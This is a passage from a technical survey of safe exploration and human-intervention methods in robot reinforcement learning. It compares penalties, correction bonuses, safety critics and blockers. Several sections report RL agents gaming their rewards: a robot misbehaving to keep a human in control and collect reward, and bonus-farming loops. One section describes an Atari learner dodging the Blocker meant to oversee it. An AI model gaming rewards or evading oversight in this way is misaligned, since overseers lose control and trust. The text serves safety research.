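Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by testing quantile thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On Pick-Cube, every threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 eventually led to similarly high success rates, but 0.1, the most cautious, took longer. After 4,000 training steps, its success rate was 10% below that of 0.7. The robot also learned noticeably less efficiently with 0.9, the least cautious threshold. On Arrange-Boxes, 0.9 was the only threshold with a final success rate below 80%.

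The choice of threshold had little effect on the final result over most of this range, which is encouraging for anyone picking a threshold for a new task. However, Zhang and colleagues chose different values for different tasks. They also discuss the comparison only in terms of success, so it is not known how many violations the slower learning at 0.1 might have prevented.

A low number of violations can be misleading, because a robot that rarely pushes a box will rarely push one out of the workspace. Zhang and colleagues saw this in another experiment. GAINS uses an unusually large threshold in its loss function, κ = 10, so that a rare success produces a strong learning signal. When they set κ to the usual value of 1, the robot committed fewer violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7%. They explain that the value of success then spread back to earlier steps too slowly, so the robot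 behaved cautiously and made too little progress.

The smaller κ may also have made the robot more pessimistic. It brings the critic's estimates closer to true quantiles, so the lowest estimates for a risky movement drop further below its average. Stronger pessimism could therefore explain some of the loss in success, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of slower learning.

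### Why caution can perpetuate itself

A robot that overestimates an action's value will try the action, see a poor result and correct the estimate, but it may never try an action it underestimates, so that error stays. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls this problem "pessimistic underexploration" and attributes it to using a lower bound on an action's value to guide exploration.

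*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a minimal example. A learner can choose left for a reward of 0.1 or right for a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0, and the learner always picks the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. If it goes left first, the estimate for left rises above 0 while the one for right stays at 0, so it goes left forever and gets 0.9 less reward than it could on every attempt. This happens half the time, even though going right is not dangerous.

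In GAINS, bad luck could have a similar effect. Suppose the USB arm finds a quick way to insert the connector that leads to a takeover in only one attempt out of ten. As before, success returns 9 and a takeover returns −1. In its first three tries, the arm succeeds twice and suffers one takeover, which happens in about 24% of runs. If the critic believed exactly what these tries showed, it would compare the quick insertion with the safe but slow alternative, straightening the connector first, as follows:

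| Quantile threshold | Quick insertion after three tries | Straightening first | Quick insertion once the critic knows the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (average) | 5.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the arm still slightly prefers the quick insertion, so it keeps practising and can discover how good the movement is. At 0.5, it switches to straightening and gets no further evidence about the quick insertion, although it would prefer that movement if it knew the true risk. At 0.1, more evidence would not change its choice. A real critic would not fit three tries so exactly, but the example shows how a slightly lower threshold can make a robot keep avoiding a good movement after a few unlucky tries.

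GAINS partly protects against this. The selection rule is pessimistic, but the policy that proposes the candidates trains on averages. In the example, the quick insertion has the higher average even after the unlucky start, so the policy proposes it more often as training continues. Once only one proposal in twenty is a straightening movement, a set of ten candidates contains none about 60% of the time, and the arm then tries the quick insertion anyway. These attempts give the critic new data, but the robot also becomes less cautious as its policy changes, whether or not the quick insertion is safe.

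The overseer can also break the cycle by performing the movement that the robot avoids, since the critic learns from the overseer's actions too. This helps only if the overseer happens to intervene at the right moment and choose that movement.

Pessimism can also fade because the robot improves. Early in training on the box task, pushing a box towards its target sometimes succeeded but often led to a takeover or a violation, so the estimated returns varied widely. Later, even the lower quantiles rose above 6, which is about the return for a success 17 steps away with a discount factor of 0.97. The critic estimates the return from continuing with the current policy, so a push becomes less risky once the policy has learned to control the box afterwards. But the critic's estimates can only reflect this improvement if the robot, or the correcting policy, keeps pushing boxes.

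### Why some caution saves practice

The robot learned less efficiently with a threshold of 0.9 than with 0.7, although the higher threshold is less pessimistic and might be expected to hold back exploration less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the success reward. A return of 10 can outweigh the penalties in the upper part of the range, so a less pessimistic robot chooses risky movements and learns less efficiently.

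Risky movements waste practice because a violation ends the attempt. Suppose that pushing each of the three boxes carries a 20% chance of a violation. The robot then completes all three pushes in about 51% of attempts. If caution reduces the risk to 5% per push, that figure rises to about 86%. The cautious robot gets more practice with the last box and reaches the success reward more often. Without that reward, the critic can't learn the value of the earlier steps. These numbers are invented, but the effect should grow with the length of the task. Violations matter less for sample efficiency on a short task like lifting a cube, where a failed attempt wastes at most 50 steps.

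A robot can therefore learn faster with a moderate level of pessimism than with either extreme. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in general: too much optimism causes overestimation, and too much pessimism causes underexploration. It recommends setting the level of pessimism separately for the critic and the policy. GAINS similarly applies its quantile threshold only when choosing a movement, not when training the critics or the policy.

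The same kind of critic can also support optimistic exploration. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li (2026) estimates costs with truncated quantile critics and uses their uncertainty to guide the learner towards unfamiliar actions while limiting the cost incurred during data collection. Li reports high sample efficiency on tasks including navigation and driving. This approach needs a numerical cost, which an overseer's takeovers provide only indirectly.

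### A safe fallback with deliberate exploration

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also combines caution with a search for new data. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but not very good, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot tries to improve on this policy and falls back on it whenever a new action might lead to too much harm. A computer decides when to fall back, so the method needs no human overseer.

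SOOPER measures harm with a separate cost and sets a budget d for the total discounted cost of an attempt. It also trains several neural networks to predict what the robot's actions will do. Where the networks disagree, the robot has too little data, and SOOPER adds this disagreement to the predicted cost:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c_k + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_k\rVert\big)\Big]$$

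Here c_k is the cost k steps from now, σ_k is the disagreement, and λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The formula assumes that the robot takes action a and then follows the prior policy. At step t, the robot may carry out its proposed action only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The first sum is the cost so far. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4, and the networks predict a further cost of 3. Ignoring discounting, if disagreement between the networks adds 1, the total is 8 and the robot goes ahead. If the action is unfamiliar and disagreement adds 5, the total is 12 and the prior policy acts instead. GAINS's selection rule has almost none of this pessimism about missing data. The disagreement term would count against the untested press in the USB example even if every predicted outcome looked good.

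The robot plans its improvements in the learned model. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior policy would have to step in, and the robot receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. Stepping in therefore lowers the robot's reward, as it does under an intervention penalty, but nobody has to choose by how much. If the robot could safely earn 8 by continuing and the prior policy would earn 5, the robot loses 3 when the prior policy steps in. If the prior policy would earn nearly 8, the robot loses almost nothing.

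When planning, SOOPER also gives a bonus to actions on which the networks disagree. The same disagreement raises an action's estimated cost in the safety check, so the robot seeks new experience only where its budget can cover it. As it collects data, the networks agree more, the estimated costs fall and the safety check permits more actions. This keeps SOOPER from being too cautious to collect the data it needs to correct itself.

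### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps to its cost budget in every training episode. They also bound the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy that stays within the budget. Over N episodes, this loss grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

apart from a constant factor. Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's environment and itself grows with N. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. With Γ fixed, for example, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average loss. The bound counts reward lost while the robot is still learning, whereas some earlier guarantees covered only the final policy.

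The proof needs strong assumptions. Outcomes must change smoothly with the robot's actions, with a known limit on how abruptly, and the environment's random noise must follow a normal distribution. The networks' disagreement must reliably reflect their errors. The prior policy must also be safe, and from any state it must incur no more cost than the best permitted policy would. For an arm with a connector half inside a slot, the prior policy would have to be able to back out of any position without doing more damage than necessary. Contact also makes outcomes change abruptly, because a movement of less than a millimetre can determine whether the connector slides in or hits the edge.

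The budget limits expected cost, so a serious accident could still happen in a single attempt. Wendl and colleagues list stricter guarantees about particular states as future work.

### The race car and the simulated tests

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that rose with speed, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The car started with a policy from a simulator that did not exactly match the real car. By the end of training, it earned about twice the reward of that starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

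They then replaced the simulator policy with one trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget. This suggests that a team without a good simulator could still use the method. However, the recordings came from the earlier simulator-trained policy, so collecting them already required a reasonably safe way to drive the car.

A simulated navigation task shows how the prior policy affects sample efficiency. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER, which falls back on the prior policy when an action looks unsafe, learned faster than an earlier method that braked instead, although both started from the same policy. Braking kept the robot within its budget but did not move it closer to the goal. Two versions that learned their main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

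The researchers also varied pessimism and exploration separately on a task in which a cart swings a pole upright. More pessimism kept the robot within its safety limit more consistently, while less pessimism improved performance. A medium exploration bonus worked best. With a small bonus, the robot did not expand the set of actions it considered safe, and with a large one, it practiced low-reward actions too often.

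On this task and a simulated version of the race car, the robot relied on its prior policy less as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues let simulated attempts continue past the point where the prior policy would take over, costs remained high on both tasks, because the robot received no signal that its plans would trigger the takeover.

SOOPER and GAINS have not been compared on the same task. SOOPER needs a safe starting policy, a numerical cost and a learned model of what the robot's actions do. GAINS can start without any of these, but it relies on a person to notice danger and take over. On the USB task, the person can see that the connector is about to bend a pin, whereas SOOPER would need a sensor or a classifier to turn that danger into a cost.

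## Rewarding human corrections instead

RLIF and GAINS penalise the robot's last action before a takeover. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), from Teegavarapu and colleagues, instead adds a small bonus to the person's actions after the takeover and leaves the robot's last action unpenalised. The bonus draws the robot's exploration towards the corrections.

The idea comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of human supervisors, who mostly took over when progress had stalled and whose corrections were often poor. The actions that fully trained robots preferred usually had values at least as high as people's corrections in the same states, although robots and people both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers think that robots and people had often settled on different solutions to the same task. A robot that copied every correction could mix the two solutions, so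 the researchers treat a correction as a hint about where to explore.

### How the bonus works

Every step under human control earns a bonus b, set to 0.025 in the main experiments, where success pays 1. The robot's own steps earn no bonus. Q-OIL trains two critics on the same stored steps:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) - (r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

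$$L_{\text{opt}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - (r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

I is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise, and a′ is an action drawn from the policy. The task critic is an ordinary critic. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's value for everything after it. The policy then shifts towards actions to which the optimistic critic gives high values, and a second term with weight 0.1 pulls it directly towards the person's actions.

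A correction can therefore gain at most 0.025 over its estimated task value. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Teegavarapu and colleagues used, this gain offsets a delay of about 3 steps when success is 10 steps away, and about 7 steps when it is 100 steps away. Early in training, when the critics' estimates are near zero for almost every action, 0.025 is enough to make the correction look best. Later, the robot can drop a clumsy correction once it has found a clearly better action.

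Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade by itself, because human steps make up a shrinking share of the buffer as takeovers become rarer. This works best where the robot has adopted the person's movement. If the buffer holds 20 human steps and 180 nearly identical robot steps, the average bonus for that movement drops from 0.025 to 0.0025. But if the robot has switched to another movement, the human steps are the only records of the person's movement, so its average bonus stays at 0.025. The imitation term doesn't fade in either case, since its weight is fixed.

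### Why one critic is not enough

Suppose Q-OIL had a single critic that included the bonus and also used its own estimates for later steps. In the USB episode, the robot presses the tilted connector against the slot at step 50, and the person spends steps 51 to 70 straightening it. Once the policy had learned to imitate the correction, the critic's estimate for the press would include the 20 bonuses that follow, which add about 0.45, almost half the reward for success. The robot would learn to press the connector in crookedly and then straighten it to collect the bonuses.

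The critic can also count the same bonus many times. Suppose the person once made a useful movement, and the robot can repeat it and undo it, over and over. A single critic may estimate a bonus of 0.025 on every second step, which adds up to

$$\frac{0.025}{1-0.99^2} \approx 1.26$$

This is more than the robot could get by finishing the task. The robot's own repetitions earn no bonus, so new data would slowly correct the estimate, but the robot would waste practice in the meantime.

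Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where a simple learner had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal while an imperfect expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the bonus spread to every cell the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the policy reached it. On simulated robot tasks, larger bonuses lowered success with a single critic, but with two separate critics success stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

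Rewarding corrections had failed in a similar way before. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which every human action earned a reward of 1. The policy learned nothing useful. It kept misbehaving because this kept the person in control, which earned the reward.

The second critic stops only the bonus from flowing back to earlier actions. If the person's correction leads to success, the task critic still passes the task reward back to the press, a problem that *ReF-HIL* also describes. Unlike Q-OIL, *ForceRFT* (2026) prevents this by ending the robot's segment at the takeover when learning values, so later success gives the earlier actions no credit.

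### What the bonus achieved

Four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, for 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. These budgets tested fast learning, since they were much shorter than the 50,000 steps HIL-SERL's run took on the real USB task.

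Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a real Franka arm to drop a pen into a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the competing reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training, and each test had only 10 or 20 attempts. If the differences are in percentage points, the smallest is one or two attempts.

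Two further tasks used a two-armed robot with a pretrained VLA. The comparison on these tasks isolates the effect of the bonus better, because the competing method, BC+RL, also combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but had no bonus or optimistic critic.

| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | Full completion, 30 attempts | 0% | 50% |
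| | Takeovers during training | 36 | 17 |
| | Steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Full completion, 10 attempts | 30% | 70% |
| | Steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on the backpack task is far too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts, but each method was apparently trained only once, and results can vary between training runs of the same method. On the coffee task, two equally good policies would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in Q-OIL's favour about 9% of the time. On the backpack task, takeovers fell by more than half, but the share of steps under human control fell by just over a quarter, so the takeover count overstates the reduction in human control. If the runs were about equally long, each takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL.

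With simulated experts that never failed, most methods learned quickly and imitation was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest experts, which succeeded only 42% to 58% of the time. The bonus therefore seems most useful for corrections like those real people gave in the study.

These experiments mainly measured success, successes per 1,000 steps and the share of steps under human control. None counted safety violations. The share of steps under human control is a poor substitute, because the Franka arm's supervisor also took over when the robot was merely stuck. Software also kept the arm inside a safe region, so the experiments can't show how dangerous its exploration would have been without that limit.

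### Penalty and bonus together

In the USB episode, GAINS would penalise the press at step 50, while Q-OIL would give a bonus to each of the person's 20 steps. The rules never assign a penalty and a bonus to the same step, so they don't contradict each other.

A penalty depends on the overseer interrupting at the right time, while a bonus depends on how well they correct the robot. If the overseer promptly yanks the arm back from the slot, the penalty is accurate, but Q-OIL rewards the yank. If the overseer interrupts a long hover and then inserts the plug neatly, the bonus rewards useful movements, but the penalty punishes a harmless hover.

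Q-OIL can teach the robot to recover from a crooked press, but the bonus gives it no reason to avoid one. Once the robot can recover by itself, a crooked press lowers its reward only by delaying it, even if each attempt wears the pins a little. A penalty discourages crooked presses but doesn't show the robot how to straighten the connector.

A simple way to combine them is to put the penalty in both critics and the bonus only in the optimistic one. With a penalty p on the last robot step before a takeover, the targets would be

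$$y_{\text{task}} = r - p + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r - p + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The penalty would then spread back to earlier mistakes, while the bonus would stay with the corrections. A single critic would not work because the leaked bonus of 0.45 would more than cancel GAINS's penalty, which is 1 against a success reward of 10, or 0.1 on Q-OIL's scale.

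When the penalty spreads back to earlier actions, an operator's habits can also distort the estimated returns. To avoid this, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict takeovers and uses the prediction only to adjust the policy, keeping it out of the critic's targets. This separates the penalty from the task value, much as Q-OIL separates the bonus, but it also gives up the mechanism RLIF uses to trace a takeover back to a tilted grasp 30 steps earlier.

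Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with five methods, none of which gives a bonus for corrections, and Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with RLIF but not with GAINS. Both methods beat RLIF, but these results don't show which is better, because the tasks and overseers differed. Q-OIL's simulated overseer compared the robot's progress with its progress nine steps earlier, so the single step that RLIF penalises often had little to do with the takeover. In GAINS's simulations, trained policies supplied reliable corrections, which might have suited Q-OIL as well. A fair test would compare a penalty, a bonus and both together, using the same people and tasks, and would count violations as well as successes.

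### Comparing the person's action with the robot's

A takeover also shows that the person preferred their own action to the one the robot was about to take. Peng and colleagues use this comparison in their method, PVP. While the person is in control, PVP records the movement the policy would have made. Training pulls the critic's value for the person's movement towards 1 and its value for the robot's proposed movement towards −1. PVP sets these values directly instead of assigning rewards, because the robot never carried out its proposed movement and so there is no outcome to reward.

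Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use the same pairs to change the policy, and let the critic learn only from the task reward and the actions that the arm really executed. If a_p is the person's action, a_w the robot's rejected proposal and ã an action from the current policy, the extra loss for the policy is

$$L = \beta(s)\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

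Minimising it moves the policy's action towards the person's and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s), a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network outputs, controls how strongly. Its training target in states where the person intervened is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the critic values the person's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the policy catches up, it falls to 0.5. With task returns between 0 and 1, the target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, so it never switches the guidance off completely. A second loss pulls the gate towards 0 in states where the robot acts without interruption.

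The systems would therefore treat the USB episode as follows:

| System | Robot's press, step 50 | Robot's unexecuted proposals, steps 51–70 | Person's actions, steps 51–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF and GAINS | Negative reward | Not used | Ordinary experience |
| Q-OIL | Ordinary experience | Not used | Bonus and imitation |
| PVP | Ordinary experience | Value pulled towards −1 | Value pulled towards 1 |
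| OHP-RL | Ordinary experience | Policy moves away | Policy moves towards them |

Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real Franka arm. It succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. On the same tasks, HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16%, and a modified version of PVP reached 100%, 32% and 34%. SiLRI, the method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, came closest with 100%, 46% and 66%, so OHP-RL had a clear lead over it only on the ball task.

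On the bell task, a fixed gate of 0.5 lowered success to 76%. Training the gate towards 0.5 in intervention states, while still pulling it towards 0 elsewhere, kept success at 100% but slowed the robot from 2.4 to 3.0 seconds per attempt. Most of the gain in success seems to come from limiting the guidance to the right states. The critic's comparison of the two actions mainly made the robot faster.

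Mo and colleagues also tried corrections that only moved the robot away from danger, not closer to the goal. Success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI. An overseer concerned with safety will often make this kind of correction. It keeps the robot safe for the moment, but a system that learns from the correction itself may learn to retreat. As with Q-OIL, no count of safety violations was reported for OHP-RL, so the evidence that it approaches the bell more safely comes only from example trajectories.

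### Letting values sort the corrections

Controlling a humanoid robot with dexterous hands is hard enough that even skilled operators hesitate and fumble after taking over. *ROVE* therefore combines a penalty with an optimistic estimate of what can follow. It subtracts 1 for each step and 500 for a failed attempt. It also subtracts 500 for a takeover, at the end of the adaptation stage. With no discounting, a state just after that point, 45 steps from success, is worth about −45, while a state just before it is worth about −545. The mistake that led to the takeover therefore keeps a low value even when the rescue succeeds.

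The same state can appear in good and bad attempts, so ROVE's critic uses an expectile that gives more weight to the better outcomes. Suppose half the recorded attempts from a state are worth −45 and half are worth −545. The average is −295, but an expectile at 0.9 (an illustrative value) is −95. ROVE uses the upper part of the range to estimate, from outcomes already in the data, how well a recovery can go, whereas GAINS uses the lower part because it has to choose a movement that could go wrong now.

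The system then labels the 30% of action sequences that improve the estimated value most as good and the rest as bad, and trains the VLA on both with their labels. When the robot acts, the system steers it towards sequences of the good kind. Human corrections are not automatically labelled good, whereas RECAP, a competing method, counts every human action after the adaptation as good. ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP with the same robot data, although the two methods also trained their critics differently. HG-DAgger, which copies all the corrections, did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

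Over three rounds of practice and retraining, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (20 attempts per test) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts per test). The robot doesn't update its policy while it practises, so if the optimistic critic overrates a recovery, the robot can keep trying it until the next retraining, with the operator there to step in.

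## Predicting interventions and blocking actions in advance

Penalties and bonuses only change what a robot does in later attempts, so some systems also train a separate model to estimate how likely an action is to lead to an intervention or a failure. If the estimate is too high, the system can reject the action before the robot moves, even when the critic predicts a large reward.

### A classifier that imitates the overseer

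Saunders and colleagues built an early version in 2017 for a program learning to play Atari games. In each of three games, they chose one outcome to count as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

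If B(s, a) is the Blocker's score for action a in state s, the game received

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } B(s,a) \le \tau\\ a^* & \text{if } B(s,a) > \tau\end{cases}$$

where a\* is a safe replacement. A missed catastrophe mattered more than a false alarm, so the threshold τ could start very low and rise only until the learner was able to make progress.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
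|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other learners, including one they had trained to seek out the catastrophe.

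These catastrophes were easy to block because a person could prevent all of them at the last moment. In Pong, moving the paddle up is enough. Losing a point is harder to prevent because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a car may already be too close to brake in time, so a system that judges single actions has to recognise the danger well before it becomes visible.

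### Why a penalty alone never reached zero

Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with a penalty alone. In the penalty-only condition, a person blocked catastrophes at the start, and then the learner could cause them but received a large penalty each time. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the learner could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learner kept causing them anyway, at a low rate that did not appear to be falling to zero.

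A learner must make a mistake before it can learn from it, but this explains only the early catastrophes. To find out why catastrophes continued, Saunders and colleagues let a learner master Pong with the Blocker on and counted how often it still attempted the catastrophe.

| How the trained learner played | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Drew its actions at random from the policy | 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes | 3 |
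| Always took the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

Attempts fell when the learner stopped learning but not when it always took its most probable action, so random exploration was not the main cause. Saunders and colleagues attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting. Once the learner avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer receives penalties there, but updates from the rest of the game keep changing the same network. After the learner had mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

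The Pong learner discarded its experience after using it. A robot with a replay buffer keeps training on old penalties, so it should forget more slowly. But old penalties make up a shrinking share of the buffer as it grows, and if the robot forgets and tries a penalized action again, the penalty comes too late to prevent that attempt.

### How the learner got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably been trained on few images like this, and it did not prevent these deaths. The death rate rose almost to the level without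 oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table above. But the researchers knew what to fix only because they could watch the learner die thousands of times.

Labels are also expensive, and they become more so as the learner gets safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

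$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs for one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours of human time. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A robot that starts with a good policy trained on demonstrations has this problem from the start.

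### Planning around predicted interventions

To stay on the pavement, a robot needs to turn before it reaches the edge, so it helps to predict interventions several steps ahead. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did this with a small wheeled robot in *LaND*. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it hit something, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The recordings covered 17.4 km in six hours and contained 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres.

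The network receives the current camera image and a sequence of H planned steering commands. For each future step it predicts the probability d̂ that the person will have disengaged the robot. A planner then searches for the sequence

$$a^*_{t:t+H} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H}} \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h} - g\rVert^2\Big)$$

The second term keeps the robot near a desired heading g, such as a left turn at a junction, and α sets that term's weight. The robot executes only the first command, then plans again from the next image.

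Suppose the predicted probabilities of disengagement over the next three steps are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 for driving straight, and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for steering left. The totals are 1.15 and 0.45, so the robot steers left, even though driving straight looks safer for the first step. Training treats a disengaged robot as disengaged for the rest of the sequence, so an early disengagement adds more to the total than a late one.

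On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot drove 87.5 metres on average before a disengagement. A policy that imitated the recorded driving averaged 13.4 metres. A reinforcement learner with a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise, almost the same reward that RLIF later used, averaged 2.0 metres.

This comparison is weak evidence about intervention penalties in general. The reinforcement learner had to learn offline, which makes overestimates hard to correct. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild the method because its inventors had not released their code. Their own network had an easier task because it predicted recorded events a short distance ahead instead of learning from its own estimates of later values.

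LaND also improved with more training. After the network trained on another 1.3 km of pavement, the average distance on that stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. Part of the gain may come from training and testing on the same stretch.

LaND ranks the available sequences, just as pessimistic exploration ranks candidate movements, so the robot carries out the least bad sequence even if they all look bad.

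### Putting a limit on the probability of failure

A safety critic allows a system to refuse. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train one to estimate the discounted probability of a future safety violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here c is 1 if the state is a violation, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Risk spreads back to earlier actions as an intervention penalty does, but it has its own scale from 0 to 1, so a large success reward can't outweigh it as one can in GAINS.

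The robot has two policies. A task policy looks for reward, and a recovery policy learns to choose actions with low risk. At each step the system executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The discount affects how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8, the limit is 0.2, and the robot is certain to commit a violation if the task policy keeps control. Eight steps before the violation, the risk estimate is 0.17, so the task policy stays in control. At seven steps the estimate is 0.21, and the recovery policy takes over. An arm that acts ten times a second then has 0.7 seconds to stop, which may or may not be enough.

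The critic needs examples of violations before training begins, and Thananjeyan and colleagues take these from recorded data. People can collect these examples under controlled conditions. For the USB task, they could deliberately ruin a few old motherboards.

When the recovery policy replaces an action, the system stores the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed. Otherwise the task policy would never learn what its proposals lead to, and might keep making the same unsafe ones. But this also credits the unsafe proposal with the safe outcome of the recovery action. If the task policy proposes pressing the connector in at an angle and the recovery policy lifts it instead, the angled press appears to lead to a harmless detour. The task policy may keep proposing it, so the safety critic has to stay on after training.

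Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best earlier method in six simulated settings, and three times as efficiently on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. This is better evidence about safety than most studies of intervention penalties provide, because the researchers counted violations directly.

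### Comparing an action with a safe alternative

A fixed limit works badly where every action is risky. The system then rejects all of the task policy's proposals, even if the recovery policy can do no better. SAILR, a method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced, compares the proposal with what a backup policy μ would do. It blocks the proposal if

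$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where Q̄ estimates the risk of a violation if the backup policy takes over afterwards, and η is the extra risk the system accepts. For the USB arm, the backup policy might be to lift the connector slowly. With invented numbers, the two rules would behave as follows:

| Situation | Risk of backup action | Risk of proposed action | Limit of 0.2 | SAILR, η = 0.05 |
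|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector clear of the slot | 0.01 | 0.15 | Allows | Blocks |
| Connector already jammed | 0.60 | 0.62 | Blocks | Allows |

SAILR lets the robot explore in the jammed position because the backup policy offers little protection there. This is reasonable if jams are rare, which requires the backup policy to be safe from the start of each attempt.

After a block, the backup policy controls the robot, but in the training data the attempt ends at the blocked action with a penalty of −1. The learner therefore loses all further reward and gets no credit for the rescue, unlike the task policy in Recovery RL. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this data.

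### What SAILR guarantees without its blocker

Wagener and colleagues prove a result about the finished policy π̂ with the blocker switched off. Let p be the size of the penalty and Δ the amount by which the learner falls short of the best possible return on the modified data. Combining their results gives

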